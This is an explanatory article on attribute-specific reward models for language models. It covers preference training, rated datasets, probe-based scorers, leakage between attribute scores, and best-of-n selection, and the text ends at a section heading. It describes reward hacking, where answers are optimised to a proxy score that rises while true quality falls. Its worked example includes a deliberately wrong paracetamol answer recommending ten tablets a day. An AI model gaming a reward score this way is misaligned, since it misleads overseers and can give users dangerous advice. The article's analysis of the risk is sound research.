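# Attribute-specific reward scores for language models: selecting and training better answers, and the risk of over-optimisation

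## Language models, reward scores and what it means to optimise one

An attribute-specific reward score is a number that a learned model gives to a language model's answer for one named quality, such as clarity, factual accuracy or empathy. Developers can have a language model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest, or train the model on the score so that it writes high-scoring answers without this selection. Both practices grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a single learned score covers everything people like or dislike about an answer. Scoring each attribute separately makes it easier to see why an answer scored highly. The main risk remains, because every score is an estimate, and optimising for high scores also favours answers that the estimate overrates.

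The question of how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day shows most of the difficulties. The reference answer comes from the British NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, which gives the dose as one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. People who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose, and everyone should avoid taking the tablets with other medicines that contain paracetamol, such as cold and flu remedies.

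### Sampling answers from a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and the text so far, and then a random draw settles which one appears. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

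The RLHF Book's *Definitions* uses the reinforcement learning term "policy" for such a distribution over possible answers. The policy is the language model that writes the answers, as distinct from any model that scores them.

Since the draws are random, the same question can get a different answer each time. Suppose the policy gives "eight" an 85% probability and "ten" a 5% probability after the words "up to". About one answer in twenty will then recommend an overdose, and it will read as smoothly as the others.

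Variation of this kind makes up a good part of the difference in quality between answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), nine language models answered 497 prompts five times each. About 25% of the variance in the judged usefulness of the answers came from differences between draws by the same model on the same prompt, while the average difference between models accounted for 7.4%. (Inconsistent judging would inflate the 25%, since noise in the ratings ends up in the same term.)

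Medical answers vary too, though less in recent models. In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 79 questions, five times each. At least one of the five answers differed enough to change what a patient would understand on three questions for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and nine for Claude. The older ChatGPT-4 was much less consistent. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool*, an expert graded 30 answers to each of 30 questions on orthodontic radiology, and the grades varied on half of the questions. On four of the remaining questions, all 30 answers were wrong, so choosing among them would not have helped.

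Four sampled answers to the paracetamol question might look like this, with invented scores. Clarity and accuracy are scored from 1 to 5, and the overall score has no fixed range, as in an ordinary reward model.

| Answer | Text | Clarity | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Take one or two 500 mg tablets whenever you need them, up to ten a day. | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Short | Up to eight 500 mg tablets a day. | 4.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
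| Dense | Maximum 4 g per 24 h in divided doses of 0.5–1 g at intervals of at least 4 h, inclusive of paracetamol in combination products; consider reduction below 50 kg. | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Muddled | Two tablets, then maybe two more after a couple of hours, but eight is the limit, or four if they are the large ones. | 2.6 | 2.8 | −0.4 |

The short answer scores slightly lower on accuracy because "a day" is less precise than "in 24 hours". Someone following it could take eight tablets in the evening and start again after midnight.

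### How a reward model learns from preferences

A reward model is a learned function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a number. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the usual construction, which adds a small linear layer to a language model. The language model already turns the prompt and answer into an internal vector at the last token, and the linear layer converts that vector into a single score.

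The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a person preferred ($y^+$) and one that the person rejected ($y^-$). Nobody has to say how good either answer is. To get from such choices to scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets the scores take any value, positive or negative, and a line of algebra then gives

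$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

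The short answer scores 1.3 and the muddled one −0.4, a gap of 1.7. Since $\sigma(1.7)$ is about 0.85, the reward model predicts that 85% of people would choose the short answer. The loss is 0.17 if the person in the data chose the short answer and 1.87 if they chose the muddled one. In the second case, training shifts the weights to narrow or reverse the gap. Repeated over many thousands of pairs, this amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

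The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 to all four overall scores in the table changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. An overall score of 1.3 therefore means nothing on its own. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*, because the training pairs never compare answers to different prompts. Such shifts cannot change which of the four paracetamol answers scores highest, but they can change which answers are kept when someone pools answers to many prompts and keeps those with the highest scores.

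In practice, the prompt-level part of the score can contain some useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and used reward models to select the top 30% of all the responses. They then selected again after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, which doesn't change how the responses to any one prompt are ranked. For three reward models trained only on preference pairs, the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. These models had therefore learned something about which prompts had good answers, although nothing in the loss guarantees this.

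*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to read two answers side by side and output a letter for the better one, using the probability of that letter as the score. According to Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a single number per answer is still the most common format because it is simple and fits directly into reinforcement learning. Wu lists poor interpretability among the format's drawbacks.

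### What one overall score hides

The crisp answer recommends too many tablets, and the short answer is right but leaves out the warnings. Both have an overall score of 1.3, so the reward model predicts that each would be preferred half the time. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues against a single score because nearly the same number can go to a well-written answer with wrong facts and to an accurate answer that leaves things out. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell which fault to fix.

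Separate scores show the difference. The crisp answer scores highest on clarity, at 4.8, but lowest on accuracy. The dense answer scores highest on accuracy, at 4.9, though many readers would struggle to follow it. The short answer is second on both. Which answer is best depends on how much accuracy one would give up for clarity, and the scores don't determine that. Neither score measures completeness, so the missing warnings don't affect them.

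There is good evidence that people's overall ratings blur these qualities in this way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 model outputs for ten kinds of error, while a different group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. A regression showed that refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less. The language models in the study are long out of date, but the finding is about the raters, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to weigh these errors in the same way.

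In the same study, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make some outputs sound assertive and others hesitant, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own more careful ones. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the tone was assertive. An "accuracy" label from a hurried reader therefore partly reflects how confident the answer sounds, and a scorer trained on many such labels could give the crisp answer well over 1.4.

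Specialists who rate attributes separately find differences between them. In the lung cancer study, two thoracic surgeons scored the chatbots' answers for accuracy, completeness, clinical relevance and readability. The three systems did not differ significantly in accuracy, but ChatGPT scored highest on completeness and Gemini on readability. Scores for accuracy, completeness and relevance had correlations between 0.42 and 0.76, so each gives some information about the others but cannot replace them.

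### Two uses of a score, and how far each moves the policy

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-n, which samples n answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. With the four answers above, a clarity scorer would return the crisp answer and an accuracy scorer the dense one. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged and requires generating n answers for every question. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates answers, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. After enough training on clarity, a single sampled answer would tend to look like the crisp one, on this question and on others.

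Different as they are, both methods replace the original distribution over answers with a new one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes them in one notation for this reason and measures the change in each with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original policy $\pi_0$ and a changed policy $\pi$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

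The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the answers that the changed policy gives. In a simplified example, the original policy can produce only the four answers in the table, each with probability one quarter. If nothing changes, the divergence is zero. If the crisp answer rises to 70% and the others fall to 10% each, the divergence is about 0.45 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the policy always gives the crisp answer, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

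For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, whatever the scorer, so bounding it doesn't require the probabilities. The bound is 0.64 nats for four samples and about 6 for a thousand. There is no such formula for a trained policy. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the usual estimate, which is to sample answers from the trained policy, compute the log-probability of each under both the trained and the original model, and average the difference. Lambert adds that KL is not a true distance, since swapping the two policies generally changes the result.

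KL is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get a comparable effect. This is partly because a policy can change a lot without getting better or worse. A policy that switched from "paracetamol" to "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug, would show a large divergence but give the same advice. Within a single method, however, Gao and colleagues got smooth and predictable curves using KL, and it is still used to measure how hard someone has optimised.

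### Proxy score and gold score

Those curves need a second quantity, because a rising score does not by itself show that the answers have improved. The score being optimised is called the proxy score, and the one an experiment treats as the true measure of quality is called the gold score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a gold reward strictly, as one that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences. No such reward is available, so experiments use human judgement or a stronger scorer instead.

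Gao and colleagues used a stronger reward model as the gold standard, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. This makes the gap between proxy and gold scores easy to measure at any point. However, the gold model is also a reward model and scores some answers wrongly. Wahi therefore asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

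All optimisation on a learned score assumes that if the proxy is good, raising the expected proxy score should also raise the expected true reward, a premise stated in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). This can hold even if the proxy's scores are wrong in absolute terms, because the damage comes from errors that change the order of the answers. A proxy that rates every answer two points too high still ranks them correctly, and Wahi notes that using it for best-of-n does no harm.

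Suppose the gold score for the paracetamol question is a pharmacist's rating. The clarity score is then a proxy with a serious ranking error, since it gives its highest score to the answer the pharmacist would rate lowest. The accuracy score is also a proxy, but a better one here. A ranking error matters more when more answers are sampled. If one answer in twenty recommends ten tablets, a sample of four contains such an answer about 19% of the time, and a sample of a hundred does so more than 99% of the time. Researchers call it over-optimisation, or reward hacking, when the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has begun to fall.

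## How a scorer for a single attribute is built and checked

The quality of an attribute score depends on the labels and the method that turns them into a number. Developers can train a model to predict human ratings, train it on choices between two answers, prompt a language model to judge the answer, or read the attribute from an unchanged model's internal vectors. These methods need different labels, and the cost of scoring an answer can differ more than tenfold between them.

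### Regression on human ratings

The most direct method is to ask people to rate answers on each attribute and train a model to predict their ratings. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used one language model to write four answers to each of about 10,500 prompts. Some 200 annotators then rated the answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence (consistency and clarity of expression), complexity (how much expertise the answer reflects) and verbosity (how much detail it includes). After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained. Correctness meant including all the pertinent facts without errors, so the short paracetamol answer would lose points for leaving out the warnings. An "accuracy" scorer that checks only the facts an answer states would not penalise it, so two scorers with nearly the same name can rank the same answers differently.

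The successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has fewer answers but more ratings of each. At least three people rated each of its 21,362 answers. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.791 in the final data, after they clarified the guidelines and discarded about half of the annotations. Some of that rise comes from the selection, because they kept the three ratings of each answer that agreed most. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428, perhaps because nearly all the answers were coherent and the raters had little to tell apart.

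The scorer has the architecture of an ordinary reward model, except that its linear layer returns five numbers, one per attribute. Training minimises the mean squared error between these predictions $s_k$ and the human ratings $t_k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(s_k(x,y) - t_k\big)^2$$

If the raters score an answer 3 for correctness and the model predicts 3.6, the squared error on that attribute is 0.36. One pass through the model produces all five scores. The ratings also fix the scale, so a 3 should mean the same on every prompt, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee.

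Llama 3 70B picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, 66.1% of the time when trained on the first dataset and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2. Better ratings may explain only part of the gain, because the answers in HelpSteer2 also came from stronger and more varied models.

### One pairwise model per attribute

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is clearer than to give either one a number. A pairwise attribute scorer uses the same architecture and Bradley–Terry loss as an ordinary reward model, but annotators choose the answer that is clearer, or more accurate, instead of the one that is better overall. Each attribute needs its own model and its own pass over every answer. *LexReward* (2026) avoids the extra passes by merging three pairwise Chinese legal scorers into one model.

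A few hundred pairs can be enough to train a scorer. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used human comparisons of political texts for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. They trained a small model, DeBERTa-v3-large, on 500 grandstanding pairs, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human scale. The best result from prompting much larger models was 0.66. With all 32,308 pairs, the small model reached 0.78. On advertisement negativity, however, a prompted 72-billion-parameter model remained marginally ahead (0.92 against 0.91) even when the small model was trained on all the data. Regression on scores derived from the same comparisons needed more data than pairwise training.

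Pairs can also be built from ratings. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converted scientists' ratings of research hypotheses into comparisons between hypotheses rated by the same scientist. A harsh rater and a generous one who agree on the order then produce the same labels. The study also tested three prompted language models on these comparisons, and all three sometimes did worse than random guessing.

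### A prompted judge with a written rubric

Prompting a language model to score answers requires no training. The developer writes a rubric for what counts as clear or accurate, puts it in a prompt with the answer, and asks the model for a score. This uses compute during scoring, because the model has to process the rubric and generate a verdict for every answer.

Scores from prompted judges tend to bunch on a few numbers. When Licht and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 9, Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Such a judge is of little use for choosing among ten answers if it gives eight of them the same score. A common remedy is to ignore the number the judge would print and average over the probabilities $P(j)$ it assigns to each possible number:

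$$s = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{9} j \, P(j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{9} P(j)}$$

If a judge gives "8" a probability of 0.9 and "7" a probability of 0.1, the probability-weighted average is 7.9. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 7.6, even though the most likely answer is still "8". Licht and colleagues found that averaging usually improved the scores, but it barely helped with Llama-3.3-70B, which put almost all its probability on a single number.

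A rubric can also break an attribute into yes-or-no criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting each verdict from the same model: letting it write the verdict, comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and training a linear classifier on its internal vector at the last token. On science questions, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the classifier scored 0.835 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight. The written verdicts scored 0.443 and the probability comparison scored 0.449.

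That comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and then scored against them. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7B model to write out GPT-4o's verdicts itself, its score rose to 0.708, closing about two thirds of the gap. On their other dataset, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than the classifier. GPT-4o's verdicts are also imperfect. In a manual check, people agreed with them on 90.9% of the criteria (weighted by importance), and most of the disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity.

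The classifier's main advantage is speed. When used as the reward in training, an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts spent 10.7 times as long judging as the 1.7B classifier. But the classifier still needs a separate pass for each criterion, because the criterion is part of the prompt.

### Linear probes and Multi-Head ProbeRM

A probe is a linear model trained on the internal vectors of a frozen network. Wang and colleagues' Multi-Head ProbeRM uses five probes and leaves the rubric out of the prompt, so the rubric affects only the training labels. To score an answer, the model processes the prompt and answer once, and all five scores come from that pass.

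Most of the work goes into the rubric. Wang and colleagues started with 70 pairs of answers for which they knew the human preference. GPT-6.1-Sol proposed a rubric for each pair, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, used it to rank the two answers without seeing the human choice. If the ranking came out wrong, GPT-6.1-Sol revised the rubric, up to ten times. This produced 68 working rubrics. A selection procedure that favoured variety cut them to 29, and GPT-6.1-Sol generalised these into 25 criteria, five for each of five attributes:

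- Accuracy covers correct facts, consistent numbers and timings, and no invented sources or figures.
- Compliance covers answering every part of the request and obeying its limits on length, structure and format.
- Clarity covers logical order, accessible wording and the absence of filler.
- Coverage covers the information someone needs in order to use the answer.
- Fidelity covers keeping to the tone, premises and roles that the prompt sets up.

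Two teacher models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, then scored 20,000 answers on each attribute from 1 to 5. The training target is the average of the two scores, so targets come in steps of half a point.

The scorer starts as an ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on 95,017 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and then froze it. From six of its layers they take two vectors each, one at the token that ends the answer and one averaged over all the answer's tokens. Joined together and standardised, these form a vector $z$ of 30,720 numbers for the 4B model. Each attribute $k$ has its own weights $w_k$ and bias $b_k$:

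$$s_k(x,y) = 1 + 4\,\sigma\big(w_k^{\top} z(x,y) + b_k\big)$$

Since $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1, the score always lies between 1 and 5. The crisp paracetamol answer would score 4.8 on clarity if the expression in brackets were about 2.9, and 1.4 on accuracy if it were about −2.2. Training uses a smooth L1 loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly for large ones, and this limits the effect of a few odd labels. ProbeRM averages the five scores to get an overall score.

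Splitting the score into five barely improved the overall ranking. Averaged over four benchmarks and two model sizes, the full system picked the better answer 67.04% of the time. A single probe trained on the average of the five targets reached 66.42%, and the ordinary reward model from the first stage reached 61.86%. Most of the gain therefore came from the teachers' ratings and the richer set of internal vectors. The split added 1.08 points for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 4B model, and the second figure could easily be noise. Separate scores add almost no overhead here, but their main benefit must be diagnosis.

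They are also fast. The 4B version scored all four benchmarks in 1,351 seconds, while AutoRubric, which prompts a model of the same size with a written rubric, took 23,668 seconds.

### Leakage between attribute scores

A score called "accuracy" should fall when the facts get worse and stay the same when only the wording changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a judge has to pass both tests and that agreement with human labels doesn't show that it passes either. They trained models that were given only the surface form of the answers, and these still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

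Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on ProbeRM. They took 200 good answers and had DeepSeek-4.1-flash write five damaged versions of each, one per attribute. Human reviewers corrected the edits so that each mainly harmed the intended attribute. The table gives the average fall in each score.

| Edit damages | Accuracy score | Compliance score | Clarity score | Coverage score | Fidelity score |
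|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Compliance | 0.332 | 0.633 | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.578 |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.174 |

In every row, the score for the damaged attribute fell most, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the probes tell the attributes apart. The columns support this less well, because all five scores fell most when the edit damaged clarity. Clarity edits cut the compliance score by 0.858, almost as much as they cut the clarity score (0.929) and more than compliance edits did (0.633). They cut the accuracy score by 0.630, about four times as much as edits that made the facts worse did.

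The clarity edits may have been more drastic, as the test doesn't equalise the amount of damage. Some overlap is also legitimate, because an answer that ignores a requested structure is both less compliant and less clear, and an unclearly stated dose can amount to a wrong one. But the accuracy score averaged 3.65 after the factual damage and 3.18 after the clarity damage, so on average this scorer would rate a clear answer with worse facts above a confusing one. The accuracy score rose on 24 of the 200 answers when the facts got worse.

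For these answers, undoing the clarity damage would raise the accuracy score four times as much as undoing the factual damage. If a policy's answers vary more in clarity than in factual accuracy, best-of-n on the accuracy score will often return the clearest answer, and training on it will largely teach the policy to write clearly. This favours answers like the paracetamol one, which is clear but wrong. Leakage also makes the other scores unreliable for monitoring. If a developer trains on clarity and the compliance score rises too, compliance may have improved, or the score may just be responding to the clearer prose.

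The probes carry some information specific to each attribute. After Wang and colleagues removed what the other four attributes could predict, each probe's scores still had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.79 with the teachers' labels for its own attribute. But those labels come from language models, and one of the two teachers also wrote the damaging edits. The study's human judgements cover only which answer was better overall, so they cannot show whether the accuracy score reflects what people would call accuracy.

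Human ratings of different attributes also overlap. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.943, so a scorer has little data from which to learn the difference. A high correlation can be genuine, since accurate answers usually are more helpful, but it can also come from a halo effect, where a rater's general impression influences every separate score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separates the two by measuring the correlation that remains between trait scores after a statistical model accounts for each essay's quality. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for language-model judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On a second set, it was 0.37 for the language models and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. Using language models as labellers therefore doesn't necessarily make the overlap worse.

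### What general reward models encode

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MRMBench to test whether separate attributes can be found inside a reward model for overall preference. They freeze the reward model, train a linear classifier on the model's vector at the last token, and measure how well the classifier predicts human labels for harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. Each task has an easy version with two classes and a hard version with three.

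On the hard version, the classifier for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B was right 87.3% of the time on harmlessness but only 51.5% on correctness, and no other model in the main results did better on correctness. Tulu-2-DPO-13B was 17 points worse than GPM on harmlessness but somewhat better on complexity and verbosity, and Huo and colleagues report that no model ranked high on everything. Results on the easy version are harder to interpret because five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that the classifier was just choosing the more common label every time.

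Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a policy. For every attribute, a reward model's accuracy on the hard version of MRMBench had a correlation above 0.8 with how often the resulting policy beat the starting model on that attribute. But the ten reward models differed only in their base model and amount of preference data, and more data could improve every attribute at once. The correlation therefore supports MRMBench as a general test of quality, but is weaker evidence that a policy becomes more correct because its reward model encodes correctness well.

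### Reducing the cost of attribute labels

If overall preferences teach a model little about correctness, training it requires labels for individual attributes. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, has roughly 64,000 prompts. Comparing one pair of answers per prompt on ten attributes would take about 640,000 labels.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, try to buy only the labels that teach the model most. Their reward model must first predict ten named concepts $c_k$, including correctness, safety and readability, and can compute the reward only from those:

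$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

The weights $w_k$ depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, has a similar design. Each pairwise label marks which of two answers is better on one concept.

To decide which label to buy next, the method estimates the expected information gain. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the first answer is better on the concept. It varies across the versions of the model that fit the data so far, and with $H$ for entropy, the gain is

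$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]$$

If two plausible versions both predict 0.5, the gain is zero because their predictions are the same. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the gain is 0.37 nats because the label would help identify which version is wrong.

Labels chosen this way improved concept accuracy faster than randomly chosen ones, while accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same. Requesting labels where the predicted concept scores were most uncertain gave no clear benefit. The evidence is preliminary. A GPT-4o judge supplied all the concept labels, and Laguna and colleagues computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those labels, so people played no direct part in either. The benefit also disappeared when they switched the underlying model from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3, which they suspect had already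 been trained on UltraFeedback.

### Length and style as confounders

Length is the best-known example of a quality that affects the scores for other qualities. In most preference data the longer answer wins more often, partly because it contains more, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. This was one reason for collecting the HelpSteer data, which rates verbosity separately from helpfulness. In HelpSteer2 the two ratings correlate at only 0.06. A model trained to predict verbosity separately should be less likely to treat it as part of helpfulness, but this method works only for confounders that have been measured.

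*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that doesn't need a list of confounders. A language model names the attributes that should determine quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes while changing as little else as possible. The reward model trains on each pair of original and rewritten answers with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which teaches it to respond to the named attributes.

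A second set of pairs teaches it what to ignore. Crome takes two existing answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. As replies to a question about bicycle tyres, the dense paracetamol answer and the muddled one are equally useless, so any difference in their scores must come from length, tone or formatting. For a score difference $\Delta$, the loss on a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

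It is smallest when the two scores are equal, at 0.69, and rises to 1.02 for a gap of 1.7.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base, Crome averaged 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for a standard Bradley–Terry model and 83.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Nearly all of the advantage over RRM came from safety questions, and Crome was 3.3 points behind RRM on difficult chat questions. Srivastava and colleagues also tested pairwise models, which compare two answers directly, on inputs that were paraphrased, given irrelevant text or otherwise altered without changing their meaning. Crome did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, but its accuracy was still about 20% lower than on the original inputs, compared with a 22% drop for RRM.

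Crome produces one overall score, but the same kind of training pair could reduce leakage between attributes. For example, an accuracy scorer could train on two answers that differ only in clarity, labelled as a tie. Such pairs are hard to produce because rewriting an answer to make it clearer often changes its length or content.

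## Choosing the best of n answers by score

Best-of-n only samples, scores and selects answers, so a developer can apply it even to a model whose weights they cannot change. The n answers are sampled independently for the same prompt with the same settings. If several tie for the highest score, the choice between them is random.

A pairwise scorer compares two answers without giving either a number, so it needs a different routine. Srivastava and colleagues shuffle the answers, compare the first two, and then compare the winner with each remaining answer in turn, which takes n − 1 comparisons. Because the first answer has to win every comparison to be chosen and the last has to win only one, the result depends partly on the shuffle if the scorer's outputs are inconsistent.

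### How selection changes the distribution

For a given prompt, let $F(s)$ be the probability that one sampled answer scores $s$ or lower. The highest of n independent scores is at most $s$ only when all n of them are, which happens with probability $F(s)^n$. If scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, differentiating gives the probability density of returning answer $y$:

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,F\big(s(x,y)\big)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)$$

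*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form because it makes best-of-n comparable with reinforcement learning. Both methods multiply an answer's original probability by a factor that rises with its score. In best-of-n, the factor depends only on how the answer ranks among everything the policy might write for that prompt. With n = 16, the very best answers become almost 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

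The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns. Let $u = F(s(x,y))$ be an answer's percentile, as a number from 0 to 1. Ordinary samples have percentiles spread evenly over that range, and the returned answers have density $n u^{n-1}$. The average of $\log u$ over the returned answers is then

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = -\frac{1}{n}$$

and the divergence follows:

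$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. A scorer that gave each possible answer an arbitrary score would move the policy just as far.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for language models it is only an upper bound, because a model has a finite set of possible answers and can produce the same one twice. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 0.81 at n = 5 and keeps growing with n.

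For a discrete policy, let $F^-$ be the probability that a sample scores strictly lower than a given answer. Best-of-n then returns that answer with probability $F^n - (F^-)^n$. Suppose again that the paracetamol policy can write only the four answers, each with probability one quarter, and that an accuracy scorer picks the best of four samples. It returns the dense answer 68% of the time, the short one 25%, the muddled one 6% and the crisp one 0.4%. The dense answer isn't returned more often because it is absent from all four samples about 32% of the time. The divergence is 0.59 nats, slightly below the bound of 0.64. At n = 64, the scorer returns the dense answer almost every time, so the divergence is close to its maximum of log 4, or 1.39 nats, while the bound is 3.17.

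The gap is small when every answer is unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest probability the policy assigns to any single answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The formula is therefore nearly exact for essays and long explanations, but its value can be far too high for a short factual reply that the policy often repeats word for word. For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on the original probability of the answer that best-of-n returned.

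### Why extra samples bring less and less

The returned answer's average percentile is n/(n + 1), which is also its probability of outscoring one fresh sample from the policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on this probability when answers can tie. The last column of the table shows how far the best score lies above the average if the scores follow a normal distribution.

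| Samples | KL bound (nats) | Win rate against one sample | Expected score gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.34 |

Going from one sample to four raises the win rate by 30 percentage points, while going from 16 to 64 takes 48 more samples and raises it by only about 4 points. Once the best answer so far scores close to the highest the policy can reach, most new samples score lower and don't replace it.

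Best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for how much it changes the policy. Gui and colleagues derive the policy with the highest win rate at each KL divergence. At the divergence of best-of-4, their formulas give that policy a win rate of about 80.4%, compared with 80% for best-of-4.

All these win rates come from the proxy score that does the selecting, and the gold score may rise less or even fall.

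### Compute cost and adaptive n

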